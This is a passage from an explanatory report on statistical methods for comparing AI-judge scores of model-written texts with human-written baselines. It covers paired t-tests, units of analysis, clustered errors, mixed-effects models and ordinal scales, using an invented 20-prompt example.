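# Statistical tests for comparing AI-judge scores of model-written texts with a human-written baseline

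## What is being compared when an AI judge scores model texts against human ones?

To evaluate how well language models write, researchers can use another language model, the AI judge, to grade their texts. Several models, or several settings of one model, write texts for the same set of prompts. The judge grades these texts and human-written texts for the same prompts against a written list of criteria. Researchers then compare the two sets of grades to learn whether the models write worse than people, better, or about as well. Grades vary from prompt to prompt, so a gap between the two averages may be due to the choice of prompts. A statistical test measures how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance if there were no real difference.

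A legal memo or a short story has no answer key, and researchers use AI judges to score such texts mostly because expert readers are slow and expensive. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 judgments of legal texts from practising attorneys and valued the attorneys' time at roughly $48,500.

### From prompts to a table of scores

The evaluator picks n prompts and obtains one human-written text for each as the human baseline. Each of k variants then writes a text for every prompt. A variant can be a different model or the same model under a different instruction or setting. The judge receives one text at a time, in a prompt that also contains the task and a rubric, and ideally nothing in the prompt identifies the writer.

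A rubric is a list of criteria with a description of what each score level means. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one overall score, from analytic ones, which split quality into m criteria and yield a score for each. Analytic rubrics provide most of the useful detail but also cause most of the statistical problems. As a precaution, researchers commonly query the judge separately for each criterion. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 graded student essays from 0 to 10 on five dimensions plus overall quality, in six separate calls per essay, so that one score could not influence another. It briefly justified each score before giving it, and used the same sample essays and scores that the human graders had trained on.

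Small choices in the set-up change what the scores mean. In the rubric protocol of *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model writes a new rubric of four to six weighted criteria for each paper section. The judge scores the human and model versions on each criterion, and code takes the weighted mean. Because the criteria are tailored to each section, one such as "clarity" may not appear in every rubric, so only the weighted mean is comparable across prompts. The code also multiplies that mean by a length penalty, which gives full credit to texts between 88% and 115% of the human text's length, so the human text can never lose points for length.

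A judge can also pick the better of two texts instead of scoring each one. Yang and colleagues found that this worked much better in their legal tasks. They had a model write texts at three intended levels of quality, and pairwise choices recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubric scores. But a pairwise choice gives a winner and no score per criterion, so it needs different statistics from the ones covered here.

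The scoring step produces a long table. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes the usual layout as one row for each item, condition and score. If the rubric has several criteria, each row also needs the criterion's name.

### The running example

This report uses an invented study as its example throughout. The study's numbers are round so that readers can check the arithmetic by hand.

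There are 20 prompts, with one human text for each, and four variants, A to D, that each write one text per prompt. The judge scores every text from 1 to 10 on accuracy, clarity, structure, style and completeness. So n = 20, k = 4 and m = 5, and the table holds 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 scores, of which 100 belong to human texts. Every score has a standard deviation of 1.0, meaning that scores typically lie about a point from their average. On any one criterion, the scores of two sources on the same prompt correlate at 0.5. For the first prompt, the rows for the human text and variant A might look like this:

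| Prompt 1 | Accuracy | Clarity | Structure | Style | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Variant A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Difference score | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

A difference score is the variant's score minus the human text's score on the same prompt and criterion. The bottom row is the difference vector of variant A on prompt 1. Almost all of the analysis that follows uses these differences, because subtraction removes whatever made the prompt easy or hard for both writers.

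Subtracting one score from the other requires a human text and a model text for the same prompt, which some studies don't have. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 human stories with 100 model stories on 11 criteria, but the model stories were written for a separate set of 100 prompts, so the stories could not be paired. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares two independent groups. The AI stories scored higher on all 11 criteria, though much of that gap may be due to the judge's own bias.

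*SurveyBench* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a real study closer to the example. The researchers took 20 computer-science topics with one published survey article each, had four AI systems write surveys on the same topics, and used an AI judge to score five content criteria from 1 to 5. When the judge scored whole surveys without a human one for reference, the human surveys averaged 4.94 and the four systems between 4.97 and 5.00. For the main results, the researchers set the human surveys' score at 5 and showed the judge each machine-written survey together with its human counterpart. The systems then averaged between 4.03 and 4.42. Some of that reversal may come from the judge having a good survey to compare against, but some of it is built in, since no system can beat a baseline fixed at the top of the scale. In the running example, the judge scores the human texts like any others,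 so the model texts can score higher.

### The basic statistics, on variant A's clarity score

Suppose the human texts average 7.0 for clarity and variant A's texts average 7.5, so the 20 difference scores average +0.5. We don't need a test to know that A scored higher on these 20 prompts. We use one to judge whether A would also score higher on other prompts of the same kind, where the difference might be smaller or disappear.

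The null hypothesis is that the average difference in clarity over all such prompts is zero. To judge whether +0.5 would be surprising if that were true, we need to know how much an average of 20 differences varies by chance.

This is where covariance comes in. Covariance measures how far two columns of scores rise and fall together. For each prompt, multiply the human text's distance from the human average by variant A's distance from A's average, add up the products, and divide by n − 1. Correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which forces it to lie between −1 and 1. With a correlation of 0.5 and standard deviations of 1.0, the covariance is also 0.5. (Criteria covary as well, since a text that scores high on clarity tends to score high on structure.) The variance of the difference scores, which is the square of their standard deviation, follows from a short formula:

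variance of difference = variance of A + variance of human − 2 × covariance = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1

So the difference scores also have a standard deviation of 1.0. If the two columns were unrelated, it would be √2, or about 1.41. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n, here 1.0/√20 ≈ 0.22. If someone repeated the study many times with 20 fresh prompts each time, the average difference would typically be about 0.22 away from its true value.

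The observed average difference of +0.5 is 2.24 standard errors from zero. A paired t-test, the standard test for differences like these, gives p = 0.038. The p-value is the probability of an average difference at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. The test does not give the probability that A and the human texts are equally clear, though the p-value is easy to misread that way.

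A p-value also applies only to the judge that produced the scores. Rao and Callison-Burch had two AI judges grade research reports from OpenAI's and Google's research agents on the same 65 questions. The difference between the two agents' scores had p = 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and p = 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash.

A confidence interval gives the size of the difference along with its uncertainty. For 20 differences, the 95% interval extends 2.09 standard errors either side of the average, so the interval for variant A runs from 0.03 to 0.97. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) favours such intervals because p < 0.05 does not establish that a difference is large or meaningful, and with enough data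 even a trivial difference will produce p < 0.05. Variant A's result is statistically significant, but the data fit an advantage of 0.97 points about as well as they fit one of 0.03, which is too small for any reader to notice.

A test's false-positive rate is how often it finds a difference when there is none. An evaluator who calls every p below 0.05 significant accepts a rate of 5%. The test's power is how often it detects a true difference of a given size. If the differences follow a bell curve, a study with 20 prompts will detect a true clarity advantage of 0.5 for variant A about 56% of the time, and an advantage of a full point 99% of the time. So if the true advantage is 0.5, the constructed result had only a slightly better than even chance of being significant, and a non-significant rerun would not contradict it.

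### Five different questions

The discussion so far covers one variant and one criterion. We can use the table of 500 scores to answer several other questions, which people often conflate under the phrase "compared with human writing".

| Question | What goes into the test | Suitable kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Does variant A differ from the human texts in clarity? | 20 difference scores | Paired t-test |
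| Does variant A differ on any of the five criteria? | 20 difference vectors | Hotelling's T-squared, a t-test for several scores at once |
| Is variant A better overall? | 20 differences in a composite score | Paired t-test on the composite |
| Which variants differ, and on which criteria? | 4 × 5 = 20 sets of difference scores | Separate tests with a correction for their number |
| Is variant A as good as human writing? | Difference scores and a margin fixed in advance | Equivalence or non-inferiority test |

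The composite score in the third row is one number per text, an average of the criteria with weights fixed in advance. Comparing composite scores can easily lead to a different conclusion from the comparison in the row above. Suppose variant A truly scores half a point higher than the human texts on clarity, half a point lower on accuracy, and the same on everything else. It then differs from them on some criterion, but with equal weights it is no better or worse overall. Which result matters depends on whether the person asking wants to fix the variant or choose between it and a human writer.

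The number of tests matters for the fourth question. Even if none of the variants differed from the human texts on any measure, 20 tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average, and a researcher looking through the results afterwards would probably focus on it. An early step in Arawjo's guide to choosing a method is therefore to establish whether the user has a single comparison or a family of them.

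People get the last question wrong most often. They run an ordinary test, find p above 0.05, and conclude that the model has matched human writers. But a test with 56% power to detect a half-point difference will miss a real difference of that size 44% of the time. To support a claim of parity, the evaluator has to state beforehand the largest difference that would still count as parity, and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

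### How seldom anyone reports these statistics

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The papers came from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and dated from 2024 or earlier. Of these, 16.0% (about 71 papers) used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare the results. A paper that reported a confidence interval but no test would count towards this figure.

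The 16.0% figure covers benchmarks of every sort, and only 17.1% of the papers used an AI judge even in part, so the rate for studies like the running example could be higher or lower. A single reviewer coded most of the papers. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement across all the questions averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the decimal in 16.0% deserves little weight. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which restates the number, points out that it does not mean the reported differences are all noise. Many of them may be real, but readers cannot tell which.

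The result tables of Sun and colleagues contain only averages, so readers can't work out a standard error from them. *SurveyG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025), in which four AI judges scored surveys by four systems on ten topics, also reports standard deviations over repeated runs for every system, judge and criterion. But a paired comparison also depends on how the two sources' scores vary together across topics. In the running example, averages of 7.0 and 7.5 with standard deviations of 1.0 could give a standard error of 0.32 if the human and model scores are uncorrelated, 0.22 if they correlate at 0.5, and 0.10 if they correlate at 0.9. The half-point gap is unremarkable in the first case and strong evidence of a difference in the last. Readers can tell which case applies only if the study publishes the correlation, the standard deviation of the differences or, best of all, the scores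 for each prompt.

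## What counts as one observation, and what does a fixed baseline mean?

The t-test on variant A's clarity used 20 difference scores, one per prompt. Real studies often produce more scores because a model writes a different text each time it runs, so evaluators ask for several. Żatuchin (2026), in *Where Does the Noise Come From?*, notes that teams measuring whether language models recommend a brand commonly run each prompt five times and average the results. If variant A wrote five texts per prompt, it would have 100 clarity scores, but n would still be 20 for nearly every claim people want to make.

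### Why the prompt is normally the unit of analysis

As with the clarity test, the claim is usually about other prompts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Four more texts on prompt 1 give us more information about A's performance on that prompt, but none about its performance on prompts outside the set.

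The prompts themselves can occasionally be the whole population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. For a candidate who only has to pass that test, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

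Confusing repeated runs with separate tasks can change a ranking. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks, has error bars that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed the results of 17 models on this leaderboard. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Intervals that also allowed for variation between tasks and between the software harnesses that run the models separated none.

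### How 20 prompts turn into 100 observations

Suppose variant A writes five texts for each prompt, the judge scores each once, and the average difference from the human texts is again +0.5. Each prompt still has only one human text, so subtracting its score from each of the five model scores gives 100 differences across all prompts, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. A t-test on all 100 gives a standard error of 1.0/√100 = 0.10 and a t-value of 5, which looks like very strong evidence.

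The pooled calculation assumes that the 100 differences are independent, but the five for each prompt share the same task and human text. If that human text is weak, all five differences are too high. Averaging the five differences within each prompt and running the t-test on the 20 averages corrects for this. With the variances set out below, the standard error is then 0.195, about twice the pooled estimate. The t-value falls to 2.57, and p is 0.019. If A and the human texts were truly equal, the pooled test would report a significant difference about 31% of the time instead of 5%.

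Resampling can also account for the grouping. *evalci*, a Python library by Chandrahas (2026), draws whole groups of repeated answers at random many times and measures how much the average varies. Drawing individual answers instead would again ignore the grouping.

Likewise, a text's scores on five rubric criteria count as one observation of its quality, because they all describe the same text.

### How much do extra generations help?

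The variance of a difference score has several sources. For the running example, let the variance of 1.0 divide as follows:

| Source of variation | Variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The true gap between A and human writing varies from prompt to prompt | 0.40 | More prompts |
| Variant A would write a different text on another run | 0.25 | More prompts, or more generations |
| Another person, or another draft, would give a different human text | 0.25 | More prompts, or more human texts per prompt |
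| The judge would score the same texts differently on another run | 0.10 (0.05 per text) | More prompts, or more judgments |

Miller's formula combines these parts for two sources, A and B, which write K_A and K_B texts per prompt:

variance of the average difference = (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n

Here ω² is the prompt-to-prompt variance of the true gap, and each σ² is the variance of one source's scores on a fixed prompt. In the example, ω² is 0.40 and each σ² is 0.30, with 0.25 from the text and 0.05 from the judge. The human side has one text per prompt, so K_B = 1, and running variant A more times does not reduce the human side's 0.30.

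| Prompts | Texts by A per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.224 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.206 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.195 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.191 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.187 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.158 |

Twenty more prompts help far more than any number of extra generations, but they also require 20 more human texts, which are probably the expensive part. Miller's rule is to stop adding generations once σ²/K is small compared with the variance between prompts. In Miller's example, one model gives right-or-wrong answers to questions of evenly spread difficulty. A second answer per question reduces the variance of the mean score by a third, six answers reduce it by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

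The size of each part depends on the task. Wang compared many pairs of models on benchmarks with checkable answers and found that generation noise usually exceeded question noise. In one comparison of training runs on a coding benchmark, the standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of the standard error from the answers. Repeated generation would be very worthwhile in that case. But Wang attributes the pattern to models finding the same questions hard, and a human baseline may not behave like another model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard 22 models found the questions. If people and models struggle with different prompts, ω² will be larger and extra generations will help less.

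Having only one human text per prompt also limits how small a difference the test can detect. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten for both models reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. If only one model gave ten answers per question, the same formula would give about 10.8 points.

There is less evidence for writing tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, 100 times for each of ten wordings of the request. Variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same wording accounted for 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in the number of ideas. Because this share can differ so much between two scores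 of the same outputs, an evaluator should estimate it separately for each criterion. All ten wordings posed the same task, so the study did not measure variation between tasks.

### Does it help to run the judge again?

Repeated judgments reduce only the judge's own noise. If the judge scored each text in the example ten times, its share of the variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.01 and the standard error from 0.224 to 0.213. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, also found that the scorer added little noise in a study of models' answers to safety questions. On a second pass over 600 replies, the AI scorer gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it caused between 2% and 16% of the variability in the comparisons. But that scorer chose among a few categories, and a judge's scores on a ten-point scale can vary more.

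Averaging repeated runs doesn't help at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Suppose a judge that answers with just a number would normally give a text 7 in 60% of runs and 8 in the other 40%, for an average of 7.4. At temperature zero it gives 7 every time, so five runs provide no more information than one. The runs agree perfectly, but their score is 0.4 below the judge's normal average.

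Even these reruns can differ slightly. Haase and colleagues mention parallel processing and the way servers batch requests as causes. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, argues that controlling temperature does not by itself make an AI judge's safety verdicts reproducible. Reruns that differ still concern the same text on the same prompt, so they add no observations either.

Lowering the variant's temperature is a worse idea, because it changes the texts under evaluation. Miller describes a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly if that chance was above a half and always fails if it was below. This removes the noise within each question, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it.

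Using three different judges does not turn 20 prompts into 60 observations. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that AI judges may have overlapping training data and stylistic preferences, and so may agree for the same wrong reason. An evaluator with several judges can average their scores for each text and keep n at 20.

### What if the prompts are related?

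Sometimes even the number of prompts overstates the number of independent observations. Kaplan wrote 30 questions to test one trait and had a model paraphrase each of them six ways, which made 180 prompts. Since the paraphrases of a question have the same meaning, Kaplan counted 30 units and resampled whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together.

Clustered standard errors deal with such groups by formula. For difference scores d with average d̄, Miller's version is:

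clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

The sum runs over all pairs of different prompts in the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If related prompts tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

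| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 original problems | 1.88 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H about three, which probably explains part of the contrast. All three ratios are for the scores of single models. In a comparison with human texts, subtracting one score from the other removes any difficulty that affects both writers equally, so the correction may be smaller.

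Suppose the 20 prompts in the running example cover five topics, with four prompts each, and difference scores within a topic correlate at 0.3. The standard error rises from 0.22 to 0.31. The formula relies on a large-sample approximation, so it is unreliable with so few topics. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that error bars based on such approximations are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks. It is safer to average the differences within each topic and run a t-test on the five averages. The 95% interval for A's advantage then runs from −0.36 to 1.36, compared with 0.03 to 0.97 when treating the 20 prompts as independent.

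### Three meanings of "fixed baseline"

Evaluators often describe their human baseline as fixed, and the right test depends on what they mean by it.

In the running example, a fixed baseline means that each prompt has one human text and every variant is compared with the same 20 human texts. The appropriate test is the paired t-test. The difference scores already include the variability of the human texts, so the standard error accounts for it.

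Other evaluators have only a published average, such as "human texts score 7.0 for clarity". A one-sample t-test compares variant A's 20 scores with 7.0 as if 7.0 were exact. A's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the standard error is 0.22 and p = 0.038. The paired test gave the same result only because the correlation in this example is 0.5. If the 7.0 is itself the average of 20 human texts on other prompts, it also has a standard error of 0.22. For two separate samples, the standard errors combine as √(0.22² + 0.22²) = 0.32, and p rises to 0.12. If the average came from 2,000 human texts, its standard error would be about 0.02, and ignoring it would barely change p.

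A one-sample test is fully justified if the target is a fixed number, such as a pass mark. An average from another study is a poor substitute unless the same judge produced it with the same rubric on similar prompts. Some baselines are assigned rather than measured, like the 5 out of 5 that Sun and colleagues gave their human surveys. Such a baseline has no sampling error, but a comparison with it doesn't show how the same judge's scores would vary across human surveys.

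In the third meaning, the baseline is a single human text, or a single writer, used for every comparison. If the evaluator scores one exemplary essay and compares every model text with it, the test can show that a variant's texts score higher than that essay, but not how they compare with other people's essays.

One writer answering all 20 prompts is a less obvious case, because the table looks just like the one for 20 different writers and the paired test runs as usual. Suppose the human texts' scores have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from differences between writers and 0.10 from differences between drafts. With a single writer, the writer's effect shifts all 20 differences equally, so it adds nothing to their spread and the calculated standard error falls to about 0.21. That figure is correct for a claim about this writer, but the standard error for a claim about human writers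 in general is 0.44, and even thousands of prompts would not bring it below 0.39. Using four writers with five prompts each would reduce it to 0.28.

Haase and colleagues call this mistake the "fixed-effect fallacy", a term from experimental psychology for analysing a sampled item as if it were the only one of interest. They apply the term to studies that judge a model by a single output, but using a single human writer raises the same problem.

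### One model for prompts, writers and generations

Averaging works well when every prompt has the same number of texts and every human text has a different author. When some generations are missing, or a few writers share the prompts unevenly, a mixed-effects model can handle everything at once. For one criterion it is:

score = μ + β + P + G + W + T + E

| Term | Meaning | Variance in the example |
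|---|---|---|
| μ | Average score of human texts | None (fixed) |
| β | Variant's average advantage over human texts; zero for the human texts | None (fixed) |
| P | How well both sources do on this prompt | 0.50 |
| G | How much better or worse this source does on this prompt than μ, β and P predict | 0.20 for each source |
| W | The human writer's general level; absent for model texts | 0.15 |
| T | This particular text | 0.25 for A, 0.10 for human texts |
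| E | This particular judgment | 0.05 |

The first two terms are fixed effects, which are unknown constants that the analysis estimates, and the hypothesis test is of whether β is zero. The rest are random effects. The model treats the prompts, writers and texts as samples from larger populations, and assumes their effects are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The variances add up to 1.0 for each source. P cancels when we subtract one score from the other on the same prompt, but G does not. Its two variance shares of 0.20 add up to the 0.40 in the earlier table.

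With one text per source and prompt, one judgment of each, and a different writer every time, the analysis reduces to the paired t-test. The software then can't estimate G, W, T and E separately, but the test of β doesn't require separate estimates. Leaving out a grouping that matters, however, causes problems. In the simulations of *Bayesian multilevel multivariate logistic regression for superiority decision-making under observable treatment heterogeneity* (2022), models that ignored clusters in the data produced too many false positives.

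If one person wrote all the human texts, the model can't separate W from β, because any gap could be due to that person. Having only a few writers is not much better. Messing's intervals, which come from a similar model, should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 80% to 90% of the time when the design had as few as three prompt wordings. A simulation-based correction fixed this.

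Messing's model adds terms for the choice of judge and the wording of the prompt. In the November 2026 version of the paper, the usual standard errors are 53% to 70% too small in the safety and ideology applications, so the corrected errors are roughly two to three times as large. Kaplan and others cite a range of 40% to 60%, which comes from an earlier version. The usual errors are too small because the formula leaves out the variation between judges and between wordings, which more items do not reduce. This problem is separate from counting generations as prompts. Messing also ran a simulation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from one judge and one wording performed acceptably. With 2,000, they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time.

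These percentages don't apply to the running example because they are for averages, and the example tests a difference between two averages. A judge that scores every text half a point too low lowers both averages equally, so the difference stays the same. The difference changes only if judges disagree about how one source compares with the other, as Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges did about the research agents. Messing lists this interaction between judge and evaluated system as something the model does not yet capture. An evaluator can roughly estimate its size by having a second and third judge score all the texts and calculating A's advantage separately for each judge.

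## When is a paired t-test the right test?

The paired t-test needs only the 20 difference scores for one variant and one criterion.

### From difference scores to a p-value

Let aᵢ be variant A's clarity score on prompt i, hᵢ the human text's score, and dᵢ = aᵢ − hᵢ the difference score. The average difference, d̄, equals A's average minus the human average, so it is the same with or without pairing. Pairing only changes the estimate of how far d̄ may be off by chance.

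To get that estimate, start with how far one difference lies from the average difference:

dᵢ − d̄ = (aᵢ − ā) − (hᵢ − h̄)

Squaring both sides gives:

(dᵢ − d̄)² = (aᵢ − ā)² + (hᵢ − h̄)² − 2(aᵢ − ā)(hᵢ − h̄)

Summing this equation over all prompts and dividing by n − 1 turns the three terms on the right into the variance of A's scores, the variance of the human scores and minus twice their covariance. If the prompts that are hard for A are also hard for people, the products in the last term are mostly positive, and the differences vary less than they would if the two sets of scores were unrelated. This formula gave the variance of 1 for the differences in the running example, where the covariance of 0.5 is the variance of the prompt effect P in the mixed model.

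The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√n) = 0.50 / (1.0/√20) = 0.50 / 0.224 = 2.24

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences. Because s is estimated from only 20 differences, t follows the t-distribution with n − 1 = 19 degrees of freedom, which is slightly wider than the normal distribution. (The 20 deviations from the average must add up to zero, so only 19 of them are free to vary.) With this distribution, a t-value of 2.24 gives p = 0.038. Miller uses the normal distribution instead, which is fine for benchmarks with hundreds of questions. With 20 prompts, it would give a p-value that is too small (0.025) and an interval that is too narrow (0.06 to 0.94).

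An evaluator who overlooks the pairing and treats the two columns as separate groups gets a different answer from the same scores:

| Analysis of A's clarity scores | Standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.224 | 2.24 | 19 | 0.038 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| Treated as unpaired | 0.316 | 1.58 | 38 | 0.12 | −0.14 to 1.14 |

The unpaired test is much too conservative here. Its false positive rate would be about 0.8% instead of 5%, and its power to detect a true half-point advantage would be roughly 29% instead of 56%.

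When the model and human scores have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the average difference by a fraction equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller gives the reduction as a third in an example with that correlation, but Miller's formula gives a half. Pairing also reduces the degrees of freedom, but with 20 prompts any correlation above about 0.06 makes up for the loss.

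The correlation can also be negative, for instance if the model does best on formulaic prompts that bore human writers. At a correlation of −0.3, the paired standard error would be 0.36, larger than the unpaired 0.32. The paired test would still be the right one, because the unpaired figure would understate the uncertainty. An evaluator should choose the test based on the study design, not by running both and keeping the smaller p-value.

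### What can break the test?

A paired t-test assumes that the prompts are independent, which groups of related prompts violate. It also assumes that the average difference would roughly follow a normal curve if someone repeated the study many times. The scores themselves don't have to be normal, and on a rubric scale they can't be. Averages of many independent numbers tend towards a normal curve, and if the two sources have similarly skewed scores, subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the skew.

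Here is one set of whole-number differences that fits the running example, with an average of exactly 0.5 and a standard deviation of exactly 1.0:

| A's clarity score minus the human score | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The differences take only four values, and five prompts are ties. The average of 20 such differences is still close to normally distributed, so the t-test's p-value is a reasonable approximation. Scales from 1 to 5 produce even more ties and usually cause no serious trouble either, as the simulations below show.

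Scores at the ceiling are more of a problem. Suppose the judge gives nearly every text full marks, as it did in the SurveyBench runs without a reference survey. A ties with the human text on 16 of 20 prompts and scores one point higher on the other four. The t-test gives p = 0.042. But only four prompts separate the sources, and if each were equally likely to favor either source, all four would favor the same one with probability 1/8, so p = 0.125 is a fairer summary. If all 20 prompts tied, the standard deviation would be zero and t would be undefined. No test can recover differences that the judge didn't record, so the best remedy is a rubric whose top scores are harder to reach.

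An outlier can raise the p-value even when it increases the average difference. Suppose one human text lost its second half in copying, so the judge gave it 1 for clarity and gave A's text 9. This changes one of the differences from +2 to +8. The average difference rises from 0.5 to 0.8, in A's favour, but p also rises, from 0.038 to 0.080, because the outlier increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the average. An evaluator should plot the differences and read the texts behind any extreme ones. In this case, the evaluator should restore the missing half and score the text again.

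### Is it legitimate to average the scores at all?

Some statisticians have a more basic objection to the t-test, which is that rubric scores are ordinal. An 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not equal the step from 9 to 10. A judge might give 8s freely and reserve 10 for exceptional texts, for example. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that the labels 1 to 5 could just as well be 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, which would keep the order but change the averages.

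The sizes of the steps on a rating scale can determine which group has the higher average. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) invent a survey in which 100 Marines and 100 students say how often they feel sad, from "never" (1) to "always" (5). The students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, but 30% of the Marines answer "always", against 20% of the students. If the last step, from 4 to 5, were about ten times as large as the others, the Marines would have the higher average.

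If one group is ahead along the whole scale, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, respacing the scores can't reverse the order of the two averages. Schnuerch and colleagues argue that comparing averages or ranks is meaningful only in that case. You can check for dominance in the sample by comparing the share of A's texts at or below each score with the share of human texts. If A's share is never larger, A's average is at least as high under every spacing that preserves the order of the scores. Whether this also holds for prompts outside the sample is a separate question, for which Schnuerch and colleagues provide a Bayesian method.

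Real surveys can have this problem too. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) examines how easily respacing a scale could reverse the sign of estimates in leading economics journals. It starts with wellbeing scales and concludes that scales for trust, risk aversion and political preferences are similarly vulnerable.

Critics of averaging usually recommend an ordinal regression model. The most common kind assumes that each text has an unobserved quality on a continuous scale and that cutpoints divide this scale into the scores we see. In Syiem and Velloso's illustration, quality follows a standard normal curve. If 10% of texts score 1, the first cutpoint is −1.28, the value with 10% of the curve below it. If another 15% score 2, the next cutpoint is −0.67, with 25% below it. The model estimates the cutpoints and how far one source's quality curve is shifted from the other's. A mixed version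 accounts for the pairing by adding an effect for each prompt. The tutorial *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* covers the cutpoint model and two other families of ordinal model, and shows how to fit them in R.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, make the strongest case for ordinal models. They show that averaging ordinal scores can produce false positives, miss real effects or reverse their direction, and that an analysis of the averages can't reliably detect these errors. A post of the same title on Kruschke's blog (2018) compares the ratings of two films. An analysis of averages and an ordinal model strongly support opposite conclusions, and the ordinal model fits the ratings much better.

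A constructed example shows how such a false positive arises. Suppose the underlying clarity of A's texts and of the human texts averages 4.5, but A's texts vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 against 0.5 for the human texts. The judge rounds to a whole number from 1 to 5. A's best texts can't score above 5 to offset its worst, which score 1 or 2, so A averages 4.13 and the human texts 4.48. With enough prompts, a t-test will give a significant result.

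Defenders of the t-test can reply that this result is correct, because the test concerns the average score and A's average score is lower. It's a false positive only if the claim is about average underlying clarity, which the judge never observed. Both sides could accept every number in the example, but they disagree about which quantity the evaluator wants to know. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) draws a related distinction between ordinal data, tests that use only ranks, and models that assume only an order.

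Defenders also argue that tests of averages are robust in practice, though this argument is stronger for sums of several items than for one criterion. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that single items shouldn't be treated as evenly spaced but disagree about whether combined scales should be. Syiem and Velloso don't try to settle that disagreement.

For the running example, the reply seems good enough if the evaluator writes "A's average clarity score was 0.5 higher" rather than "A's texts are clearer by half a unit". If A and the human texts had the same distribution of scores on every prompt, relabelling the scale's levels wouldn't create a difference between them. An ordinal model isn't an easy substitute with 20 prompts, because a ten-point scale has nine cutpoints and 40 scores may leave several levels empty. With a few hundred prompts, an ordinal model is a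 sensible way to check whether it and the t-test favour the same source.

### What do the rank, sign and permutation tests really test?

The following tests make fewer assumptions about the shape of the data than the t-test does, but each has its own null hypothesis.

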